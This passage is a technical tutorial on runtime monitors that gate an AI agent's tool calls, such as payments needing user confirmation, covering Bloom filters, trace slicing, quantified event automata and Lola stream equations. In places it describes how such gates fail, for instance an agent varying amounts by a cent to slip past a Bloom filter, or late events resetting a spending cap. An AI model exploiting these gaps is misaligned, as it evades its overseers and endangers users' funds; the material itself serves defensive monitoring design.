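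**Summaries.** Some summaries are exact, such as a running total for a cap or the latest confirmation time for each pair. Others save much more memory but introduce errors. A Bloom filter is an array of bits in which each stored pair sets a few positions to 1. It recognises every stored pair, but with 10 bits per pair it also wrongly recognises about 1 in 100 pairs that were never stored. The year's 3.65 million pairs would take 4.6 megabytes instead of 365, but an agent that keeps changing the amount by a cent would get an unconfirmed payment through after about 100 attempts. If the filter stored forbidden payments instead, the same error would only cause unnecessary refusals. A simple Bloom filter also can't delete expired pairs.

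AWS advises users of Dogwood to set a retention policy because tool-call histories contain sensitive data. How deleting an event affects verdicts depends on where the event occurs in the violation form. In `pay(x, y) and not once confirm(x, y)`, `confirm` is under `not`, so losing a confirmation can only add violations, and the user may have to confirm again. In `pay(x, y) and once block(x)`, which forbids payments to blocked accounts, losing a block can only remove violations, so the gate would allow a forbidden payment. Deleting old payments can also hide violations of a cap, because it lowers the total. The retention period should therefore be at least as long as the longest window of any cap or prohibition. Blocks without an expiry date need a separate, permanent list.

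### The limits in AgentCore

AWS says that its agent platform, AgentCore, limits each time window to 24 hours, each policy to three temporal operators, and each policy engine to 25 temporal policies. An engine can therefore have at most 75 temporal operators, each covering up to one day of a single session. AWS states no limit on the number of events in that day, so an agent that makes many calls can still produce a long history.

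The payment rule needs one operator, and its single-use version needs two. If a payment depends on four independent past conditions, an author can write four forbid rules, each refusing the payment when one condition fails. Conditions that depend on each other have to stay in one rule. For example, if separate rules checked the recipient and the amount, the gate would again let Ana be paid the 900 euros meant for Ben.

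AWS publishes a metric called TemporalLatency, the number of milliseconds each temporal evaluation took. An operator can use it to see whether decisions get slower as sessions grow longer.

### Changing a rule while sessions are open

AgentCore ends open sessions when someone changes a temporal rule, because the recorded history no longer matches the new rules. The next request fails with error code 409, and the client has to resend it in a new session. Under the payment rule, the user must then repeat any confirmations that the agent hasn't used yet.

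If the operator has kept the log, replaying it avoids this loss. With 10,000 confirmations and 10,000 payments a day, a year's log contains 7.3 million events, which a monitor could process in 73 seconds at 10 microseconds per event. For a rule with a one-hour window, it only has to process the last hour of the log. But a monitor with stored tables doesn't need a log, so the log may no longer exist.

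In *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) ask when a monitor can switch rules using only its current state. They require every verdict after the switch to be the same as if the new rule had been in force from the start. They study monitors that keep a separate state for each part of the formula, and rules about the past that don't involve data.

One of their examples is a public registry that must notify users within 30 days of processing their data. If the law shortens the deadline to 15 days, the monitor can switch to the new rule because it has kept the time of the earliest processing since the last notification. Switching to a longer deadline may not be possible, because a monitor for the 15-day rule may stop counting at 15 days to save space, and then it can't distinguish 16 days from 29.

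Another rule change is impossible to make from the old monitor's state alone. Suppose the new rule requires each notification to be followed by another within 30 days. One trace has a single notification, on day 0, and a second trace has no events. Nobody has processed any data in either, so the old monitor is in the same state after both. If no further notification has arrived by day 31, the new rule is broken in the first trace but not in the second.

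Whether the operator can switch to a new rule also depends on how the old one was written. The formulas `(once P) or (once Q)` and `once (P or Q)` are equivalent, but a monitor for the first stores separately whether P and Q have occurred, while a monitor for the second stores only whether at least one has. Suppose P is a manager's approval, Q is the user's, and the company later accepts only managers' approvals. The operator can switch from the first formula but not from the second, because the second monitor hasn't stored who approved. An author who expects such a change should keep the conditions separate.

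Hublet and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether a switch is possible for these rules. The problem is PSPACE-complete without time windows. With windows and a clock that counts whole units, deciding it can take exponential memory, and with real-valued time the worst case is far higher. For rules with data, they cite Yuan's algorithm for MonPoly. The algorithm never makes a wrong switch, but it misses some that are possible.

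Shortening the payment rule's window from 60 minutes to 30 is safe, because the table contains every confirmation the new rule needs. If the operator instead extends the window to 120 minutes at 10:05, the monitor has already deleted all confirmations from before 09:05. The gate may then wrongly refuse some payments until 11:05, when those confirmations would have expired under the new rule. If the operator extends a spending cap's period from 12 hours to 24, the gate may allow too much spending for the next 12 hours, because the total may lack earlier payments. During that time, the operator should use a lower cap or get the missing payments from the bank's records.

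## Splitting the trace by parameter values

A table-based monitor reads one trace and stores the relevant values. Parametric trace slicing instead divides the trace into a separate sequence for each parameter binding, removes the data, and runs an ordinary propositional monitor on each sequence. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2012) defines the method and proves its algorithms correct. One of its examples, which requires a server to authenticate each key before using it, has the same form as the payment rule.

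### Events, bindings and slices

In their definition, a parametric event is a name together with a binding, which may leave some of the rule's variables without a value. If x is the recipient and y the amount, confirm(Ana, 50) has the name *confirm* and the binding {x = Ana, y = 50}. The event revoke(Ana), which withdraws consent for all payments to Ana, has the binding {x = Ana} and no value for y.

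Two bindings are compatible if they agree on every variable that has a value in both. The binding {x = Ana} is compatible with {x = Ana, y = 50} and with {x = Ana, y = 60}, but the last two are not compatible with each other. Two compatible bindings combine into one that has all their values.

The slice for a binding b contains the name of every event whose own binding is part of b, and nothing else.

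| Time point | Event | Slice for (Ana, 50) | Slice for (Ana, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | confirm(Ana, 50) | confirm | |
| 1 | confirm(Ana, 60) | | confirm |
| 2 | pay(Ana, 50) | pay | |
| 3 | revoke(Ana) | revoke | revoke |
| 4 | pay(Ana, 60) | | pay |

The revocation belongs to both slices. The slice for {x = Ana} contains only the revocation, because the other events have an amount and this binding does not. If it also contained the other events, a confirmation of 50 euros could justify a payment of 60 euros.

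One small automaton now works for every pair. This table gives its next state for each event.

| Current state | confirm | revoke | pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| no consent (start) | consent | no consent | **violation** |
| consent | consent | no consent | consent |

The slice for (Ana, 50) is confirm, pay, revoke, and the automaton reads it without a violation. The slice for (Ana, 60) is confirm, revoke, pay, and the last event leads to a violation. A gate would refuse that payment and leave the state unchanged.

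Slicing works with any method of classifying sequences of names, so the rule's author can use LTL, a regular expression or a context-free grammar instead of an automaton. For example, a context-free grammar can require a program to release a lock exactly as often as it acquired it. No finite automaton can check this, because it would have to count without limit.

### Updating the slices as events arrive

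The recipients aren't known in advance, so a gate has to create slices during the run. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (Reger, 2017) gives a short algorithm for this. A lookup table stores only the automaton's current state for each binding. The table starts with one entry, which maps the empty binding to the start state.

When an event with binding b arrives, the monitor goes through the existing entries, starting with those that have the most values. For each entry, it does the following:

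1. If the entry's binding is not compatible with b, skip it.
2. If the entry's binding contains all of b, update its state with the event.
3. Otherwise, combine the two bindings. If the combination is not in the table yet, add it with a copy of this entry's state, and update the copy with the event.

On the example trace, the table develops like this.

| Event | (Ana, 50) | (Ana, 60) | Ana | Empty binding |
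|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | no consent |
| confirm(Ana, 50) | consent | | | no consent |
| confirm(Ana, 60) | consent | consent | | no consent |
| pay(Ana, 50) | consent | consent | | no consent |
| revoke(Ana) | no consent | no consent | no consent | no consent |
| pay(Ana, 60) | no consent | **violation** | no consent | no consent |

The order of the search matters because a new entry's state has to reflect the earlier events that concern it. Suppose the bank can permanently block a recipient with block(x), and a confirmation doesn't lift the block. After block(Ana), the event confirm(Ana, 70) needs a new entry. The monitor reaches the entry for Ana before the entry for the empty binding, so it copies the state "blocked". If it copied the empty binding's state instead, the confirmation would change "no consent" to "consent", and the gate would allow a payment to a blocked recipient.

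The empty binding's entry represents all values that have not appeared yet, much like the reserved code in DejaVu. This helps with the login rule, which requires an extra security code for the first payment to each recipient. MonPoly rejected this rule in its natural form. When the trace is sliced by recipient, the rule needs only three states: "no login", "new" and "paid". A login has no arguments, so it belongs to every slice and moves every entry to "new", including the empty binding's. When the agent first pays Nora, the monitor copies "new" from the empty binding's entry and requires the code.

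### How many slices there can be

Suppose a rule has k variables with n values each, and every event contains only one of the variables. Each value is then compatible with all values of the other variables, which gives nᵏ complete bindings.

| Values per variable | Slices with 2 variables | Slices with 3 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

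With three variables, 300 events can produce a million slices. The table also needs entries for incomplete bindings, so it has (n + 1)ᵏ entries, or 1,030,301 in this case. Roşu and Chen mention tables with billions of entries in real applications.

Reger describes the worst case as exponential in the length of the trace, but the growth is polynomial for a rule with a fixed number of variables. A trace of m events contains at most m values for each variable, so the table for a rule with k variables has at most (m + 1)ᵏ entries. Because k is the exponent, the number of variables has the most effect on how fast the table grows.

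The payment rule avoids this growth because confirmations and payments contain both values. With 10,000 different pairs and 200 recipients for whom the user has revoked consent, the table has at most 10,201 entries. If the application logged the recipient and the amount as two separate events, the monitor would create a slice for every combination. The slice for (Ana, 900) would then contain Ana's name and Ben's amount, so the payment of 900 euros to Ana would pass again.

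The short algorithm reads the whole table at every event. Roşu and Chen's faster version adds an index that lists, for each binding, the stored bindings that extend it. For a payment whose pair is already in the table, the monitor looks up that entry directly. For revoke(Ana), the index returns only Ana's pairs, perhaps 20 out of 10,000.

New bindings take longer to process because the monitor has to search for compatible entries to combine with them. The monitor can skip this search if a binding has a value for every variable, since the search can't produce another combination. The index also takes memory, and Reger points out that its overhead still depends on the number of stored bindings.

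### When a monitor can delete a slice

Two well-known slicing tools, JavaMOP and MarQ, rely on Java's garbage collector, which frees objects the program can no longer reach. They hold the objects they monitor through weak references, which do not stop the collector from freeing them. Once all the objects in a binding are gone, the monitor can delete that binding's entry. Reger writes that without this cleanup, both tools would struggle with any real trace of significant length.

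A monitor must not delete an entry too early. Suppose a program has to close every file it opens. If the program loses its last reference to an open file, it can never close that file, so the monitor should report a violation before it deletes the entry. An early version of JavaMOP did not do this and missed some violations, but its developers later fixed the bug.

When a rule has two variables, whether the monitor can delete an entry also depends on which object is gone. A common rule for Java programs forbids using an iterator, an object that steps through a collection, after the collection has changed. Once the iterator is gone, the program can't break the rule with it, so the monitor can delete the entry. If the collection changed and then disappeared, the program could still use the iterator, so the monitor must keep the entry.

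An account number has no such end of life, since the agent may pay the same account again next year. But after revoke(Ana), all the entries for Ana's pairs are in the state that a new entry would copy, so the monitor can delete them without changing any verdict. The remaining pairs are those with current consent, which a table-based monitor would also store for `(not revoke(x)) since confirm(x, y)`.

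The system can record an event when an order, reservation or browser session ends. Reger proposes something similar for Java, using an analysis of the program's code to find where an object becomes unreachable and insert a "garbage" event there. This works best for objects that a single method creates and soon discards.

Slicing tools for Java usually compare objects by identity, so two separately stored strings with the same account number could count as different recipients. A monitor for tool calls should therefore compare canonical values.

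Logs can have the opposite problem when a new object receives the identifier of one that no longer exists. Reger has seen this in practice. If an agent deletes a temporary file and later creates another with the same name, permission to send the old file would also cover the new one. The log should record the deletion or use identifiers that are never reused.

### Quantified event automata

A slice of bare names contains no amounts or clock times, so a monitor that reads only these names can't enforce the one-hour limit or add up payments. Reger and others extended slicing with quantified event automata (QEAs), which can store and compare data within a slice. Kassem and Falcone (2019), in *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification*, use QEAs to detect attacks that make a PIN check skip or reverse its tests. Their definition has these parts:

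- A quantified variable has "for every" (∀) or "for some" (∃) in front of it, and its values determine the slices.
- A free variable has no quantifier. It stores a value that can change while the automaton reads a slice.
- A guard is a condition on a transition, such as t − s ≤ 60.
- An assignment, such as s := t, changes a free variable when the automaton takes the transition.

With ∀, the automaton must accept every slice, that is, end each one in an accepting state. With ∃, it must accept at least one. A QEA can also use both quantifiers, for instance to require that every payment has some reviewer. If no transition fits an event, the automaton either fails or ignores the event, depending on which the rule's writer chose for the current state.

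To write the payment rule as a QEA, we add the clock time t, in minutes since midnight, to each event. We quantify x and y with ∀ and leave s and t free.

| State | Event | Guard | Assignment | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | confirm(x, y, t) | | s := t | confirmed |
| confirmed | confirm(x, y, t) | | s := t | confirmed |
| confirmed | pay(x, y, t) | t − s ≤ 60 | | confirmed |

Both states are accepting, and the automaton fails if no transition fits. In the morning's trace, the confirmation for (Lena, 120) at 09:00 sets s to 540. The payment at 09:01 passes because 541 − 540 = 1, but the one at 10:05 fails because 605 − 540 = 65. The slice for (Omar, 350) contains only a payment, so the automaton fails in its start state.

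The variable t has to be free. If it were quantified too, each clock time would have its own slices. The slice for (Lena, 120, 541) would then contain the payment without its confirmation, and the QEA would reject a correct payment.

For single-use approvals, the payment transition can lead back to "start". But this version refuses the second of two identical bills if the user confirmed both in advance, as the formula with "since" did. A free variable n solves this by counting unused confirmations. Each confirmation adds 1 to n, and each payment requires n > 0 and subtracts 1. Without a time limit, a gate with this automaton makes the same decisions as the rule that compares the number of payments with the number of confirmations.

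### Withdrawals under 10,000 dollars

Hallé describes a QEA example for MarQ in which a user must withdraw less than 10,000 dollars in a 28-day period. Such an automaton can quantify over the user u, which gives each user a slice. The amount a and the day t must be free because the total combines different amounts from different days.

A simple version stores the day b on which the current period began and the total s withdrawn since then. Within 28 days of b, the guard for another withdrawal of a dollars is s + a < 10000, and the assignment adds a to s. A withdrawal of less than 10,000 dollars on a later day t starts a new period with b := t and s := a. This version can miss a violation that spans two periods.

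| Day | Withdrawal | Total in the current period | Total in the past 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 6,000 (new period) | **12,000** |

If the tool allows it, a free variable can hold the queue from the sliding-total method for spending caps, rather than a single number, so that the rule covers every 28-day window. Slicing then replaces the grouping variable.

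### JavaMOP and MarQ

JavaMOP generates monitoring code from a rule and inserts it into a Java program, where method calls serve as events. Rules can be written as state machines, regular expressions, grammars or formulas in several temporal logics. Early versions could handle only traces in which the first event of every slice had values for all the rule's variables. They could not have handled a trace in which block(Ana) comes before a payment to Ana, because block(Ana) has no value for the amount. Roşu and Chen's algorithm removed this restriction.

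MarQ runs QEAs, so it can also compare and add data within a slice.

Published claims about the speed of both tools are old. Roşu and Chen reported in 2012 that their more general method was no slower than earlier monitors, including Tracematches, which they considered the most efficient system apart from JavaMOP. In 2017, Hallé wrote that MarQ had consistently been among the fastest runtime monitors, including at the field's competition. Neither claim is about tool calls by AI agents, so anyone choosing between the tools should time them on their own logs.

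### When slicing is the better choice

Slicing works best when the instances of a rule are independent, each follows a simple protocol, and each eventually ends. Refunds are a good example, because one order's refunds don't affect another's. A QEA for them needs one quantified variable, the order o, and a free variable c for the amount that the shop can still refund:

- charge(o, a) sets c := a.
- refund(o, r) requires 0 < r ≤ c and sets c := c − r.

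After a charge of 8,000 cents and a refund of 5,000, c is 3,000, so the gate blocks a second refund of 5,000. When the return period ends, the monitor can delete the slice. An author who also quantified over the amounts would put the charge and the refund in different slices and could no longer compare them.

Slices also make violations easier to explain. To see why the gate refused Ana's 60-euro payment, an auditor only has to read the confirmation, the revocation and the payment attempt. A large service can also divide the work between servers by recipient, since confirmations, revocations and payments all include a recipient.

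A rule about several recipients together can't use a separate slice for each. To enforce a spending cap for the whole account, the monitor must slice by account and keep the total in a free variable. A limit of three different recipients per day needs a list of recipients in each account's slice, which is harder to read than a distinct count in MFOTL. Events without arguments can require many updates. In a table with 10,000 entries, every login causes 10,000 updates unless the monitor deletes all the entries except the empty one. This is safe for the login rule because a login puts every recipient in the same state.

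## Rules that mix "every" and "some"

Suppose a company lets any manager approve payments, and each approval covers one payment. The rule is "every payment to x needs a fresh approval by some manager m". The log contains the events approve(m, x) and pay(x), without amounts to keep the example short. One week, two managers take turns:

approve(m1, Ana), pay(Ana), approve(m2, Ana), pay(Ana).

Each payment has its own approval, so most people would say the trace obeys the rule. A monitor may accept or reject the trace, depending on where "some manager" appears in the rule.

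### One manager per payment or one per recipient

In MFOTL, the quantifier can stand inside "always":

`always ∀x (pay(x) → ∃m previous (not pay(x) since approve(m, x)))`.

The monitor then looks for a manager at each payment separately. It finds m1 for the first payment and m2 for the second, so it accepts the trace.

A QEA has all its quantifiers in front of the automaton. With the quantifiers "∀x ∃m", an author might use this automaton, in which every state except "failed" is accepting.

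| Current state | approve(m, x) | pay(x) |
|---|---|---|
| start | approved | failed |
| approved | approved | start |
| failed | failed | failed |

For Ana, there must now be one manager whose slice the automaton accepts from beginning to end.

| Time point | Event | Slice for (Ana, m1) | Slice for (Ana, m2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(m1, Ana) | approve | |
| 1 | pay(Ana) | pay | pay, **failed** |
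| 2 | approve(m2, Ana) | | approve |
| 3 | pay(Ana) | pay, **failed** | pay |

Payments don't name a manager, so they belong to both slices, and each slice contains a payment that the other manager approved. The automaton accepts neither slice, so the QEA rejects the trace. It corresponds to the formula

`∀x ∃m always (pay(x) → previous (not pay(x) since approve(m, x)))`.

This rule makes sense for a company where each supplier has one account manager. The English sentence fits both formulas, so whoever writes the rule has to ask whether two managers may take turns.

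If an approval never expires and covers any number of payments, the position of "∃m" makes no difference, because a manager who approved Ana before the first payment has also approved her before every later one. The two formulas differ if an approval can be used only once, has a time limit or can be withdrawn.

Some quantifiers can swap places with a temporal operator without changing a rule's meaning. `always ∀x` means the same as `∀x always`, and `once ∃m` means the same as `∃m once`. But `∃m always` is stricter than `always ∃m`, and `once ∀x` is stricter than `∀x once`. For example, "at some time point, every manager approved" requires all the managers to approve at the same time point, whereas "every manager approved at some time point" lets them approve at different ones.

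A QEA can still let managers take turns if it quantifies only x and leaves m free. The slice for Ana then contains all four events, and the same automaton accepts it.

A free variable is harder to use if a later event must involve the same manager. Suppose the manager who approves a payment must also sign the invoice. Managers m1 and m2 both approve, m1 signs, and the agent pays. An automaton that stores the latest approver holds m2, finds no matching signature, and rejects a correct payment. A non-deterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states, avoids this error. At each approval, one run stores the manager and another ignores the event, so some run holds m1 when the signature arrives.

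Tools differ on how many runs must succeed. *Quantified Event Automata* (Barringer, Falcone and colleagues) accepts a slice if at least one run succeeds. *From parametric trace slicing to rule systems* (Reger and Rydeheard, 2021) requires every run to succeed, which suits automata that describe forbidden behaviour. Under this second definition, the run that stored m2 would cause the slice to be rejected. The QEA tool MarQ supports both definitions, so the rule's author has to choose the right one.

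### What QEA adds to the original theory

Roşu and Chen allow parameters only at the front of a rule, because a quantifier inside a formula would tie slicing to one rule language. They also observe that nested parameters are harder to understand and make monitors slower.

QEA keeps the quantifiers at the front but removes three other restrictions that Barringer and colleagues identify:

- Every parameter means "for every". QEA adds "for some".
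- Every variable takes part in slicing, so its value is fixed within a slice. QEA adds free variables.
- Each event name has one fixed list of variables. QEA allows several.

The remaining restriction is the one that matters for the managers: a quantified variable has one value for the whole slice.

### Two different approvers

Some payments need approval from two people. In MFOTL, the rule is

`always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → ∃a ∃b (once approve(a, x, y) and once approve(b, x, y) and not a = b))`.

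Without `not a = b`, both variables could stand for the same manager, and one approval would be enough. The formula is equivalent to requiring that the count of distinct approvers be at least two. For larger numbers, the count is shorter to write, since requiring five approvers without it would take five variables and ten inequalities.

Slices that contain only one approver each cannot enforce this rule. Compare two traces:

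- approve(m1, Ana, 900), pay(Ana, 900), which breaks the rule;
- approve(m1, Ana, 900), approve(m2, Ana, 900), pay(Ana, 900), which obeys it.

The slice for m1 is "approve, pay" in both, so its automaton gives the same result. The monitor has to combine the results of several slices, for example with a quantifier that means "for at least two". *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) adds numerical constraints of this kind, which the original slicing theory lacks.

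A quantifier in a QEA can have a guard, so the author can write "∀x ∀y ∃a ∃b, where b ≠ a". Each slice then has two approvers, and the automaton permits a payment only after both have approved. A simpler QEA quantifies only x and y. It stores the first approver in a free variable and waits for an approval from somebody else. This version also lets different pairs of managers approve different payments if each approval can be used only once.

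### One event name with different variables

An agent that moves money from one account to another and then on to a third may be hiding where it came from. A rule against forwarding is

`always ∀y ∀z (transfer(y, z) → not previous once ∃x transfer(x, y))`.

The trace transfer(A, B), transfer(B, C) breaks this rule, where y is the destination of one transfer and the source of the other. The original theory can't represent both roles, because it must turn each event into a unique binding. If "transfer" always has the variables x and y, the two events give {x = A, y = B} and {x = B, y = C}. These bindings disagree on y, so no slice contains both events. Reger explicitly allows at most one list of variables per event name. A logger could work around this limit by recording each transfer under two names, such as received(x, y) and sent(y, z).

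A QEA puts values into the automaton before it selects the events. For x = A, y = B and z = C, the automaton's events are transfer(A, B) and transfer(B, C). The slice keeps both events with their values, so the automaton distinguishes them and reports the forwarding. Adding the guard z ≠ x allows money to go straight back to its source.

The extra roles create more slices. In this trace, x can be A or B, y can be A, B or C, and z can be B or C. Two events therefore produce 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, and only one of them fails.

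Even a QEA can only follow a chain whose length the author knows in advance. Suppose money must never return to its source through any number of transfers. Reger and Rydeheard report that slicing cannot express a similar property about the order of locks, because it depends on whether one object is reachable from another. A rule system can express it. Such a system keeps a set of facts and rewrites them at each event:

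```
Start       { transfer(y, z) → Reach(y, z), Start }
Reach(x, y) { transfer(y, z) → Reach(x, z), Reach(x, y)
              transfer(y, x) → Fail }
```

Reach(x, y) means that money from x has reached y. A fact disappears when its rule fires, so the rule's right side repeats any fact that should stay. After transfer(A, B) and transfer(B, C), the facts include Reach(A, C), and transfer(C, A) then produces Fail. With n accounts, there can be up to n² Reach facts.

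### Verdicts that reverse

A QEA's quantifiers range over the values that have appeared in the trace, so a new value can change the verdict. For example, a rule with the quantifiers "∀x ∃r ∀v" can require every supplier x to have some reviewer r who has checked every invoice v from that supplier.

| Event | Checked by r1 | Checked by r2 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice(Acme, 1) | | | reject |
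| check(r1, 1) | 1 | | accept |
| invoice(Acme, 2) | 1 | | reject |
| check(r2, 2) | 1 | 2 | reject |
| check(r1, 2) | 1, 2 | 2 | accept |

At the start, no reviewer has appeared, so the "some reviewer" condition is false. The second invoice makes an accepted trace fail, because "every invoice" now includes it. The trace still fails after r2's check, because neither reviewer has checked both invoices. A new reviewer who checked both would also have made the trace acceptable. The next invoice will make the trace fail again.

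Barringer and colleagues therefore distinguish strong verdicts, which no continuation can change, from weak ones, which describe only the trace so far.

| Quantifiers | Strong verdict a monitor can report |
|---|---|
| only "every" | failure, once one slice can no longer succeed |
| only "some" | success, once one slice can no longer fail |
| both | none |

Their check is cautious when a rule has both "every" and "some". In the trace with Ana's payments, the rejection is final because any new manager's slice would begin with a payment that this manager had not approved, but the check still classes it as a weak failure.

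An alarm at every weak failure would go off each time an invoice arrived. A better rule ties the condition to a call, as the rule for closing the month's accounts does, and lets the agent pay a supplier only if a single reviewer has checked all the invoices received so far.

Ranges taken from the trace can also cause a rejection when the agent has done nothing. If the log contains only approve(m1, Ana, 900), the QEA with "∃a ∃b, where b ≠ a" rejects the trace because there is no second manager for b. The MFOTL formula accepts the trace because no payment has taken place.

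### Which formulas carry over

Reger and Rydeheard (2015), in *From First-order Temporal Logic to Parametric Trace Slicing*, introduced a translation from a first-order temporal logic to slicing. An author who wants to move a formula to slices by hand should check three conditions:

1. **All quantifiers can move to the front.** In the payment rule, `always ∀x ∀y` becomes `∀x ∀y always`. The rule that lets managers take turns fails here, because "∃m" cannot move out past "always".
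2. **Events outside the slice have no effect.** The formula `pay(x) → previous approve(m, x)` requires an approval immediately before the payment. A login between the two violates it in the full trace but is missing from the slice. The single-use formula also contains "previous", but it is safe because a login doesn't change whether its "since" part holds.
3. **Values that never occur have no effect.** A pair that the agent never pays satisfies the payment rule anyway. The two-approver rule with "∃a ∃b" in front fails this condition, as the log with one approval showed.

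The original slicing theory also requires every quantifier to be "for every" and each event name to have one list of variables. The payment rule meets all these conditions if its time limit is removed.

Reger and Rydeheard translate QEA into rule systems and prove the translation correct. It covers every QEA that has only "for every" quantifiers, including those with free variables and guards. The translation records which quantified variables already have values in each state, so a QEA with q states and k quantified variables can need about q · 2ᵏ rules. With three states, two variables give up to 12 rules and five give up to 96.

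Rules generated by translation can be slow. On a trace of 113,333 events, the translated version of a rule about Java iterators took 175 seconds, compared with 56 for a handwritten version. Removing redundant states reduced the translated version's time to 53 seconds.

They did not know how to extend the translation to "for some" in general. An earlier rule system for one such property stores every fact and computes the verdict only when a special event marks the end of the trace, which is too late for a gate. In 2021 they said their next step was to translate rule systems back to first-order temporal logic.

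Tool support is another reason to prefer MFOTL for these rules. *QEA* (2025), an entry in the software directory gitmoss.fyi, lists a public QEA monitor as unmaintained and last updated in 2019.

### A test for independent slices

Before slicing a trace, an author can test whether one instance's verdict depends on another's by keeping the first instance's slice fixed and changing events outside it. If the correct verdict on that instance can change, the slice is too small.

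| Rule | Slice tried | Outside event that changes the verdict | Slice that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment rule | recipient and amount | none | recipient and amount |
| fresh approval by any manager | recipient and manager | another manager's approval | recipient |
| two different approvers | recipient, amount and one approver | a second person's approval | recipient and amount |
| spending cap | recipient | a payment to somebody else | account |
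| no money back to its source | two accounts | a transfer through a third account | whole trace |

If a rule can be checked only on the whole trace, slicing has no benefit, and the rule's author needs a monitor that stores facts about all the instances together, such as a rule system.

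## Stream equations and counters as an alternative to quantified formulas

A monitor can enforce a spending cap with little more than a running total for the account. In stream runtime verification, the rule's author defines that total directly as an equation. The approach began in 2005 with the language Lola, which D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues presented in *LOLA* and tested on a bus protocol and a memory controller.

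A stream is a sequence with one value for each time point. Input streams contain the recorded data, and each output stream has an equation that computes its current value from other streams. In an equation evaluated at position j, `s[k, c]` means the value of s at position j + k, or c if the trace has no such position. For example, `total[-1, 0]` is the previous total, or 0 at the first event. A trigger is a condition that reports a violation whenever it is true.

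The past operators of temporal logic become short stream equations. For instance, *Declarative Stream Runtime Verification (hLola)* (2020) in effect defines "once" as `once_A := A or once_A[-1, false]`.

### The spending cap as equations

Suppose every event supplies its amount, its date and whether it is a payment. The cap of 500 euros per calendar day is then

```
input pay: Bool
input amount: Int
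input day: Int
output before := if day = day[-1, 0] then total[-1, 0] else 0
output spent  := if pay then amount else 0
output total  := before + spent
trigger total > 500
```

The MFOTL formula for the same cap is

`always ∀d ∀s ((day(d) and [SUM y (x, y, t). once[0,1499] (pay(x, y) and day(d) and tp(t))](s; d)) → s ≤ 500)`.

On the morning's trace, the two develop as follows.

| Time point | Event | `before` | `spent` | `total` | s in the formula |
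|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | confirm(Lena, 120) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no result |
| 1 | pay(Lena, 120) | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | confirm(Omar, 300) | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | pay(Omar, 350) | 120 | 350 | 470 | 470 |
| 4 | confirm(Lena, 80) | 470 | 0 | 470 | 470 |
| 5 | pay(Lena, 80) | 470 | 80 | **550** | **550** |

Both report a violation at time point 5. The equations run once per event, so they count equal payments separately without needing a variable for the time point. They also output the total at every step, so an application can show the user how much is left.

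However, the rule's author now has to maintain the sum correctly. If an event from yesterday arrives late, `before` drops to 0, and again at the next event with today's date. An agent that had already spent 470 euros today could then spend another 500. The formula groups payments by date, so a late event doesn't erase today's sum.

### Equations without a solution

In a gate, the total should include only the payments that the gate allows:

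```
output allowed := pay and before + amount <= 500
output total   := before + (if allowed then amount else 0)
```

At time point 5, 470 + 80 exceeds 500, so the gate refuses the payment and the total stays at 470.

The shorter `allowed := pay and total <= 500` would make the two equations depend on each other at the same moment, and neither value of `allowed` would satisfy both for Lena's payment of 80 euros. If the gate allows the payment, the total is 550 and the gate should have refused it. If the gate refuses the payment, the total is 470 and the gate should have allowed it.

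Lola finds such mistakes with a dependency graph. Each stream is a node, and an edge with weight w leads from s to t if the equation for s uses the value of t at offset w. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a set of equations has exactly one solution for each input if no closed path in its graph has total weight 0. The correct gate has a closed path from `total` through `before` back to `total`. Its weight is −1, which is harmless because the monitor has already computed the previous total. In the faulty version, the closed path between `total` and `allowed` has weight 0, so Lola rejects the equations before the run. The check can also reject equations that have exactly one solution, such as `s := s and not s`, where `s` must always be false.

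### A memory bound before the run

The same graph shows how much the monitor must remember. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a stream's memory bound as the greatest number of steps that any equation looks back into it. For the daily cap, the bound is one step for `total`, one for `day` and zero for the other streams. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) multiplies the number of steps by the size of the stream's data type, which is fixed. With 8-byte integers, the cap needs 16 bytes of history, regardless of the session's length.

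Several features remove this bound or make it harder to obtain.

The equation `eventually_receipt := receipt or eventually_receipt[1, false]` refers to its own value at the next event. This creates a cycle with weight +1, so the monitor may have to keep unresolved equations until the end of the trace. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) notes that without positive cycles, constant memory is enough and each output arrives after a constant delay. However, a gate that has to decide on the current call cannot wait even one event.

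A window measured in clock time, such as an hour, can contain any number of events. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (2017), which describes an early version of Lola's real-time successor RTLola, gives no advance guarantee on the memory needed for a maximum over such a window when the input has a variable rate. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* requires every stream that uses a sliding window to run at a fixed frequency. If the stream runs once a minute, 1,440 subtotals are enough for a 24-hour sum. But a gate also has to add every payment it has allowed since the latest sum. Otherwise, two payments of 300 euros at 09:00:10 and 09:00:40 would both pass, because the sum from 09:00:00 includes neither.

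RTLola can create a separate copy of a stream, called an instance, for each value of a parameter, such as the recipient. Baumeister and colleagues note in their tutorial that a monitor for an unlimited number of objects needs unlimited memory. Each instance has a small, known size, but the number of instances is not known in advance.

### The payment rule with one stream per pair

An RTLola stream with parameters has three clauses. "Spawn" creates an instance and sets its parameters, "eval" computes its values, and "close" deletes it. In slightly simplified syntax, with the clock time `now` in minutes since a fixed date, the payment rule is

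```
output confirmed_at(x, y)
  spawn when confirm with (recipient, amount)
  eval  when confirm && x = recipient && y = amount with now
  close when now - confirmed_at(x, y).hold(or: now) > 60
trigger pay &&
  now - confirmed_at(recipient, amount).hold(or: -61) > 60
```

Each confirmed pair has an instance that stores the time of its latest confirmation. `hold` returns an instance's latest value, or the default after `or` if there is none. At 09:12, (Omar, 350) has no instance, so `hold` returns the default of −61, which is treated as a confirmation that is too old, and the trigger fires. It fires again at 10:05 for Lena's 120 euros. The MFOTL formula finds the same two violations.

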